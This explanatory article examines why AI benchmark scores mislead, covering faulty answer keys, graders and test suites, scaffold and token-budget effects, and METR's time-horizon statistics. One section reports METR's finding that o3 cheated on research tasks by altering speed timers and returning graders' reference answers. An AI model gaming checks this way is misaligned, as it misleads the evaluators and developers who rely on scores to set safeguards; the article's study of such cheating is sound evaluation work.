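Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times to see how quickly new successes appeared. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% across all 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. It then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

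Epoch AI also pooled the 32 runs with 95 other runs of various models. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 problems, or 57% of the benchmark, at least once. Epoch AI put the upper limit at 70% if all these models were run repeatedly. Of the remaining 30%, it set aside 10 percentage points as possibly faulty, which left 20% of the benchmark as sound problems that were likely beyond current models.

That last step fails with the error rate from version 2. About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, more than the 30% that Epoch AI had placed out of reach, so every problem in that 30% could have been faulty.

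If 43% of the 290 private problems were faulty, about 166 were sound, and models had together solved 165 problems as of October 2025. If all the solved problems were sound, the models had solved nearly every sound problem. But about 72 sound problems remained unsolved if errors were equally common among solved and unsolved problems. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since a small error in a problem's statement may not stop a model from giving the intended answer.

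Epoch AI's repeated runs can't distinguish problems that were too hard from problems with wrong answer keys, because the curve of successes levels off in either case. The ten problems that remained unsolved after 100 more attempts fit either explanation. The 70% may well have been an accurate limit on what those models could score on version 1, but it doesn't show how much of the mathematics was beyond them. Epoch AI would have to run the same models repeatedly on version 2 to find out. GPT-5 Pro's score of 8 out of 41 suggests that Tier 4, at least, was still hard for models of that generation.

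### Graders that misread correct answers

A grader can also reject correct answers even when the answer key is correct. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included 1,324 difficult competition mathematics problems. The grader looked for the answer after a fixed phrase and compared it with the key, so it could miss a correct answer that appeared elsewhere or used different notation. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face replaced this grader with Math-Verify, a program that extracts answers more flexibly and recognises equivalent expressions.

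Hugging Face applied the new grader to all 3,751 submitted models, which gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. The gains varied widely because a model's loss under the old grader depended on how it wrote its answers as well as how many it got right. Models that had learned the expected phrase from the examples in the prompt lost little, while those trained to put their final answer in a box could lose many points.

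Using a language model as the judge avoids the need for rigid answer formats but adds a new source of error. Different judges can grade the same answers differently often enough to change scores and rankings, and their grades differ more on harder problems.

### Tests that accept bad code or reject good code

Coding benchmarks have both kinds of error. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report from a real software project and must write a *patch*, a code change that fixes the bug. The grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix, so the tests may be a poor check on a different one.

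In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tests that were too weak. They had a language model write more tests and ran them on patches that had already passed. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The corrections changed the scores of 40.9% of entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 24.4% of those on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Because the patches were public, nobody had to run the models again.

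OpenAI later found the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks its staff had helped select. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests rejected working solutions. Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task had not asked for.

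That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that always wrote correct code but never guessed the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. A model could score above that ceiling if its training data included the original fixes, and OpenAI found signs that this was the case for leading models.

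UTBoost's corrections can only lower scores, while repairing the tests that OpenAI criticised would mostly raise them. Fixing only one kind of error would move scores in a known direction without necessarily making them more accurate. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same, instead of publishing corrected scores.

### Runs in which the model cheated

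A model can also deliberately exploit a weak grader. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described runs in which models altered the timer that measured their program's speed, or found the grader's reference answer and returned it. OpenAI's o3 used exploits like these in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on the much broader HCAST collection.

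METR reviews suspicious runs and counts the ones with cheating as failures. Counting them as successes would have added only about five minutes to o3's time horizon of roughly an hour and a half, but on RE-Bench alone it would have put o3 above human experts.

How much cheating changes a horizon depends on which tasks the model cheated on. The invented model from earlier has a 60-minute horizon and passes 20% of four-hour tasks. If half of those passes turn out to be cheating, its success rate on four-hour tasks drops to 10%, and refitting lowers its horizon to 51 minutes.

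A stronger model's horizon is far more sensitive to rescoring. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours on the same suite, with a slope of 1. It passes 97% of the 15-minute tasks, 89% of the one-hour tasks and 67% of the four-hour tasks. If a quarter of its four-hour passes were cheating, its four-hour pass rate falls to 50%. Rescoring those runs, which are fewer than 6% of the total, cuts the refitted horizon to just over four hours, about half the old one. The eight-hour figure was extrapolated beyond the longest tasks, so it depended heavily on the four-hour results.

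Whether a cheating run should count as a failure depends partly on what the score is for. The model did not do the task, so counting the run as a success would overstate what the model can be relied on to do. But the model may have been able to solve the task honestly and taken the shortcut because it was easier, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. Such an understatement matters when a developer uses the score to decide which safeguards the model needs. Models may also cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, so excluding cheating runs could leave a set of tasks that is easier than the full set.

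Closing the loophole requires rerunning the model, but it removes the need to choose and also deals with cheating that the reviewers missed. Regrading corrects only the runs that someone has recognised as cheating, so a model whose shortcuts are harder to spot keeps a higher score.

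## Changing the scaffold, the tools or the token budget

The way a tester runs a model can make it fail a task it is able to do. Without a tool for running code, the model has to write out long calculations as text and is more likely to make a mistake. If the scaffold deletes old messages to save space, the model may retry an approach that has already failed. Some testers let the model submit only one answer, so a mistake it would have fixed counts as a failure. If a run ends at one million tokens, the model can't reach a solution that needs two million.

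A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on capability. If the grader is sound and the model didn't cheat, a pass shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time. A model that fails in one setup might still succeed in another.

How far the bound lies below the model's best depends heavily on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with unusually large budgets. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. For pass-or-fail tasks, they plot a curve:

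S(t) = share of runs that have produced a correct answer by the time they have used t tokens

If S(t) is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would have given a higher score. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget, and the gain from letting the model submit more than one answer. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain from budget | Gain from further answers |
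|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

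The gains from further answers are somewhat inflated. A run keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so S(t) can never fall. In half of the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The 25.2-point gain is a lower bound on what the model can do with a reliable checker, which people usually don't have for a new question.

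### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR switched from Vivaria, the testing software it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
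| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

Each model's two intervals overlap almost entirely, which makes it look as if the software had no effect. But most of the width of these intervals comes from uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the suite, and here the tasks were the same on both sides. A *paired t-test* removes that uncertainty. For each task, the tester subtracts the model's success rate under one system from its rate under the other, then checks whether the average difference is large compared with its own standard error:

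t = mean(d) / (sd(d) / √n)

Here d is the difference on one task and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a model's success rates on 170 tasks have a standard deviation of 45 points. The 95% confidence interval for its average is then about 7 points either way, so if the average drops by 4 points between two systems, the intervals overlap. But the model mostly passes and fails the same tasks in both systems, so the differences vary much less. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error is 1.5 points and t is 2.6, so the drop is hard to attribute to chance.

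METR's paired tests of five models found that two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant differences in two or more of the five only about 2% of the time. METR takes the result as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. It also tested each of the 170 tasks across the models and found significant differences in only three, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. There is therefore no sign that the move broke particular tasks, although five models are too few to reveal small problems.

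Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by a third without a significant difference in its success rate. The drop in o3's horizon was smaller, but the difference in its success rate was significant. The significance test compares success rates across the whole suite, while a strong model's horizon depends mostly on a few long tasks. A handful of different results on those tasks can change the horizon a lot and barely affect the average success rate.

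The two systems gave nearly the same horizons for the three models that METR also compared on the new suite, and o3's disadvantage under Inspect disappeared. The disadvantage may have come from tasks that METR removed or rewrote, or the new runs may have been luckier.

METR scored GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview only in Vivaria on the new tasks. If Vivaria helped these models as it helped GPT-4o, their TH1.1 horizons are slightly too high compared with those of newer models.

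### Would the developers' own scaffolds do better?

METR normally uses one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds an adviser before each step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, so one might expect METR's time horizon estimates to be much too low.

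METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested developers' own scaffolds on two models. Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5%, so if anything the developer's scaffold did worse, but neither difference is statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest that this is because both products are designed for a user who checks the work, and METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of them on a script that didn't print the results.

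Running out of tokens doesn't seem to be the explanation. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Because Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code were still improving near the limit, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the horizon barely changed.

This is decent evidence that METR's published horizons for these two models aren't far too low because of the scaffolds it used, but weaker evidence about small differences. METR's researcher thought that better prompts might help both products moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do better in Codex. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon, but a gain well short of doubling would still match METR's January revision, which raised GPT-5's figure by 55%.

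Scores also depend on which of METR's own scaffolds is used. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Choosing the better scaffold for each model brings each score closer to the model's real capability, but it means that two neighbouring points on METR's chart may come from different scaffolds.

### FrontierMath's tenfold token budget

On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit from 100,000 to one million because models were increasingly exceeding it. It gave the benchmark a new version number and reran some recent models that had scored well. It left the other models' scores from the old limit in place.

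This can favour new models, which get the extra tokens and may also be better at using them. Suppose an older model would solve 10% of the problems with the small budget and 14% with the large one, and a newer model would solve 20% and 32%. The gap is 10 points with the small budget and 18 with the large one. If the tester reruns only the newer model, the published gap is 22 points, larger than with either budget.

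Two facts limit the damage. Epoch AI acted because overruns had become more common, which suggests that older models had hit the limit less often. McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of the oldest models they ran on FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller token budgets than those of their successors. But their comparison extends to 10 million tokens, and an older model that gains little between four and five million tokens may still have gained a good deal between 100,000 and one million.

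A tester could save money by rerunning only the attempts that hit the old token limit, but this would miss some of the effect of raising it. In its prompt, Epoch AI tells the model how many tokens it has and advises it to plan, check its answer and try a different approach if the answer looks wrong. A model that stopped at 60,000 tokens under the old limit might have kept checking if the prompt had given a limit of a million.

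### AISI's larger budgets for cyber tasks

AISI has re-estimated earlier models' time horizons with more tokens, and the changes were much larger than any in METR's software comparison. AISI measures time horizons on self-contained hacking exercises and reports them at 80% reliability. For its main trend, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under that limit.

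In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, which also runs cyber evaluations, published results for models from November 2025 and earlier, tested with far larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but less than newer ones. AISI concluded that its earlier horizon estimates were too conservative.

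It then published new figures in AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

| 80% horizon on cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier at the time of the study | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

These are sixfold and sevenfold increases. They are larger than you might expect from the gains in success rate, because a token limit mostly cuts off the longest tasks. AISI found that for an hour-long task, the successful run that uses the fewest tokens typically takes millions, and it estimates that a week-long task would take billions. Task length is only a loose guide to token use, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

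That success is also a reason to be cautious about the 14-hour figure. When AISI described the suite earlier in 2026, the longest task took 12 hours, and AISI said it couldn't calculate horizons without the limit because success rates were too high. The later estimates use a *penalised* fit, which discourages extreme values and so produces a finite number even when there are few failures. At the top of the range, that number depends partly on the penalty. The direction of the change is well supported, but it may be fairer to report the horizon as "more than the suite can measure" than as 14 hours.

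The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget. AISI's better-known figure of 4.7 months is a poor comparison for either because it covers models since late 2024 and predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above the trend.

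AISI still uses the small budget for its main trend, and admits that this understates what models can do. The limit makes results comparable over time and leaves enough failures to fit a curve. It also makes the horizon partly a measure of token efficiency, because a newer model that solves the same exercises with fewer tokens gets a longer horizon, even if an older model could have solved them all with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models use fewer tokens on the cyber tasks they can solve.

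Cost is a weaker reason for not rerunning old models. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each. At that rate, five runs on each of the 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost roughly $3,500 per model.

Testers can sometimes avoid rerunning old models by scoring only the early part of new models' runs. AISI's horizons use "token-censored" success rates, which count a run as a failure if it has not succeeded within a given number of tokens. One set of long runs therefore yields a score for every smaller budget, so a tester can compare a new model with a retired one at the retired model's budget. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new model, which might have submitted sooner if it had been run under the tighter limit.

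AISI's results don't apply to every kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from larger budgets on their software benchmarks, and METR found almost none for Opus 4.5. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as it can when testing an attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model can also check software by running it. Part of the difference is that AISI started from a budget of 2.5 million tokens, less than a third of what METR gave Opus 4.5.

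### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Other parts of the test setup can affect a score more than the size of the token budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests some models with two setups. The standard setup is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup uses the model developer's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

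*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. The gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was larger. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra, with results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose second score is from ARC Prize's *Results* page. That score must come from an adapted setup because it is well above the model's standard score.

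| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The setup affects the ranking as well. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup and trails it by 2 in the adapted one. The adapted scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models.

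GPT-6 Astra's best result cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and about $19,000 in the adapted one, so more computing doesn't explain the difference in scores. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one, which again cost less. A tester who had only raised the token budget would have missed most of what the model could do.

OpenAI had found the cause in July 2026, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public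 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later tests show the same effect. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to keep the standard setup, but the same software can disadvantage some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the software deletes it. The adapted score is the better guide to what a model can do in use.

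After testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize decided to report scores from both setups on its leaderboard, with labels. But its results page gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model: 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 100% for GPT-6.2. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 70.3% in four months, a gain of about 62 points. The other 30 points of the apparent 92-point gain come from the change of setup.

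## Correcting the statistics without running any model again

On 3 March 2026, METR refitted its success curves to correct a mistake in how it had fitted them. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The earlier figure was eleven days old, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### The penalty on the slope

METR fits a horizon h and a slope β for each model by maximising the log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve gives high probabilities to what actually happened:

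L(h, β) = Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the tasks. For each task, S is the share of the model's runs that passed, p is the success rate that the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. METR meant to maximise L alone, but until March its code maximised this:

C · L(h, β) − β², with C = 10

The extra term is a *regularization* penalty, which statisticians use to keep a fit away from extreme values when data are scarce. This one penalized steep slopes, so every curve was slightly too flat. METR left the term in the code for convenience but raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible compared with L.

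The penalty doesn't contain h, but it moved the 50% horizons anyway. For any given slope, the best h satisfies

Σ w · (S − p) = 0

The curve predicts the right average pass rate over the whole suite, and flattening it doesn't change that average. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve is above 50% over most of the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task. A weak model's curve falls to 50% among the shortest tasks, and a flatter curve does so at an even shorter one.

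The table shows the effect on three invented models, using the earlier suite with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks. Each model's true slope is 1, and the penalty flattens it to 0.9.

| Invented model | 50% horizon, true slope | 50% horizon, flattened | 80% horizon, true slope | 80% horizon, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7.5 min | 6.5 min | 1.9 min | 1.4 min |
| Middling | 60 min | 60 min | 15 min | 13 min |
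| Strong | 480 min | 557 min | 120 min | 119 min |

METR found the same pattern in its real results. The penalty had lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. It had also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's by 17%. The correction also makes the trend line slightly less steep, because the newest models' 50% horizons fell most.

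The two curves' predictions differ by less than two percentage points at every task length in the suite, but the strong model in the table still gains 16% because its horizon is extrapolated beyond the longest task.

METR's January figures, including GPT-5's 214 minutes, still included the penalty. This has little effect on the comparison between TH1 and TH1.1, because both sets of figures include it, but the January figures aren't strictly comparable with anything METR published after 3 March.

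### Why a nearly saturated suite makes the fit fragile

As a model approaches 100% on an ordinary benchmark, the uncertainty in its score shrinks, but the uncertainty in its time horizon grows because a time horizon has no maximum. Opus 4.6 failed few tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the long-task end of its curve. Tasks far from the horizon, including very easy ones, therefore determine much of the curve's shape.

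Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two, and the logistic curve fits these failures poorly. If the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on a group of easy tasks and the model passes 90%, the log-likelihood for those tasks is about as bad as if the curve had predicted 50%. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

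A model's horizon could fall by a quarter because the model became more reliable at short tasks, which is an awkward property for a measure of capability. But among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a substantial drop. The others had horizons well inside the suite's range of task lengths, so their failures on longer tasks determined the 50% point.

### Other curves, and which ones predict best

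If the logistic curve is at fault, evaluators can fit a different one. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March analysis, tried eleven alternatives. Some had thicker tails, so that a failure on an easy task had less effect on the fit. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others minimised squared error instead of maximising the likelihood, or dropped the fixed formula and smoothed the observed success rates.

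For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these changes.

To compare the curves, METR checked how well each predicted results not used to fit it. It removed all of a model's attempts at one task family, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family. It removed whole families because tasks within a family can be so alike that the result on one predicts the result on another.

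The best predictor, by both squared error and likelihood, was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. Barry saw no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, as the old penalty did, but thought pulling them towards their average might make sense. The harder he pulled them towards the average, the better the predictions became, and pulling as hard as possible gives every model the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

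With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published figure, based on the percentages METR gives. This is a fair reason to think 12 hours is too high, but it isn't decisive because the prediction test distinguishes poorly between horizons this long. The old penalised fit and the corrected one predicted about equally well, although their horizons for Opus 4.6 are 2.5 hours apart.

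With a shared slope, the 80% horizon would also be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, roughly a fifth, so it would provide no separate information about reliability.

### Leaving out the public tasks

In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%) are public, including all five from RE-Bench. A model could have seen their solutions in training, so METR recomputed the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

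A handful of tasks caused nearly all of that drop. The table lists the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: code-contest inference in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair an embedding | 50% | 100% |
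| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: local research question | 0% | 0% |

One would expect this pattern if solutions had leaked, but METR found no other sign of a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no indication that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, and the model is also strong on other problems of this kind.

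If the successes are real, dropping them discards good evidence about long tasks, and 7 hours 11 minutes is no more accurate than 12 hours. METR kept the public tasks in. Its explanation, that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon, is plausible but not very reassuring, because an equally defensible decision about 34 tasks would have lowered the headline figure by almost five hours.

### Errors in the human times

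The fit also treats each task's human time as exact. METR estimated the error in these times from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both an expert's estimate and a measured time. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4.

With random errors of this kind, the length of a task recorded as very long is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, for the same reason that the highest scorers on a noisy exam were probably a bit lucky. A model that passes such tasks gets credit for completing longer tasks than it did.

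METR first tried capping every task at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons still exceeded 8 hours, so greatly inflated times on a few long tasks can't fully explain them.

It then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the noise out of the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR made 200 extra-noisy copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the horizons, and fitted this relationship:

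horizon with added noise / published horizon = exp(b · λ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, measured in multiples of the noise already present. The published horizon corresponds to λ = 0 and a noise-free one to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the published one times exp(−b). For Opus 4.6, this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published horizon.

The extrapolation is uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. METR estimates that the adjustment would likely reduce this model's horizon by 25 to 40% under its current curve, but for frontier models generally it can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment made little difference to 50% horizons.

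METR also combined the noise adjustment with other choices. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. For the three alternative curves, the figures before adjustment are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as published | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
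| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

On the full suite, the four curves differ by 3.6 hours before the adjustment and by about one hour after it. The adjustment hardly changes the shared-slope figure. This is some further support for that figure, because sharing the slope seems to make much of the same correction without a guess about the size of the noise.

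METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon within its confidence interval, which for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This holds for each change alone, but combining private tasks with the noise adjustment puts the capped logistic and Weibull estimates just below the lower limit. The interval is also a lenient test, because analyzing the same tasks differently would shift the whole interval along with the estimate.

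Nearly all of these checks lower the recent horizons, partly because of which ones METR ran. METR didn't account for people who attempted a task and failed, because that would have required a larger change to the statistical model. Those failures suggest that some tasks take longer than the successful attempts indicate, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean could also raise horizons, since METR estimates that it would make the averages about 25% longer.

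### A bend in the curve for older models

All of these choices mainly affect the newest models. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis has its largest effect on much older ones, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A logistic curve in log time can't represent the flat stretch of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so Nguyen and Fithian replaced log time with a flexible function f that can only rise:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

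Each model has its own ability α, but all 26 share β and f, so all their results help determine the shape of f. METR had also considered a flexible curve. Thomas Kwa wrote in January that it would be better in principle, but that there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters, and that METR's calculations already needed some 300,000 fits. When Barry later gave each model its own flexible curve, the predictions didn't improve.

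A second version of the statistical model is based on *item-response theory*, the mathematics behind standardised tests. It gives every task its own difficulty, which depends on f, the task's family and a random part. It also allows for dependence between repeated runs on the same task. If those runs were independent, an AI model's runs on a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happens 83% of the time, so a sixth run on the same task adds much less information than a first run on a new one.

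Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on held-out task families, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 measures in all. The shared-slope logistic curve they started from had already beaten METR's published method on 11 of these measures, and both new versions beat that curve on all 12. Much of the gain came from six models of roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement is too small to separate from chance, so the case for the new versions depends on the pooled results.

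For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the shared-slope curve, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise their estimates for the bend. But it doesn't confirm the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, because it compares the new curves with the shared-slope curve, not with METR's published method.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores α to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's figures therefore seem to work well as a general ability scale, even where the conversion into minutes of human work is off, which may explain why its chart has remained consistent despite the wrong curve. The conversion could bend again for tasks longer than a day, and no curve fitted to TH1.1 can show whether it does. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes robustness checks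 and an appendix of time horizon diagnostics.

### The dispute over 80% horizons and growth curves

Moss (2026) also used item-response theory, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, and reached a more drastic conclusion about reliability, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on whether 80% means the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length or on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length.

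Suppose a model passes a typical one-hour task 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. Suppose also that half of all one-hour tasks are easier, with odds 16 times better, and half are harder, with odds 16 times worse. The model then passes 98% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones, so its success rate on a random one-hour task is 59%. The two definitions, success on a typical task and average success across all tasks, agree at 50% because the easier and harder tasks balance out.

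Moss originally took METR's figures to describe typical tasks. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so its figures are closer to the random-task definition, and Moss accepted that the original description was wrong. The figures still differ. For the newest AI model in the first version of the analysis, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's random-task figure was 5 minutes. Barry had built a similar statistical model using the same definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models.

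Two careful analyses differ by more than a factor of ten. Barry guesses that Moss's version treats errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which would make long tasks look less predictable than they are. That seems likely to explain part of the gap. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the 80% horizons deserve much less trust than the 50% ones.

The critique in Moss's title is about growth. Moss fitted four curves to the models' abilities over time: one with steady exponential growth in horizons, two with accelerating growth and one that levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The 50% horizon reaches one month of work in September 2028 under steady growth and in November 2027 under the faster accelerating curve. It reaches 125 years in July 2032 and December 2029, respectively.

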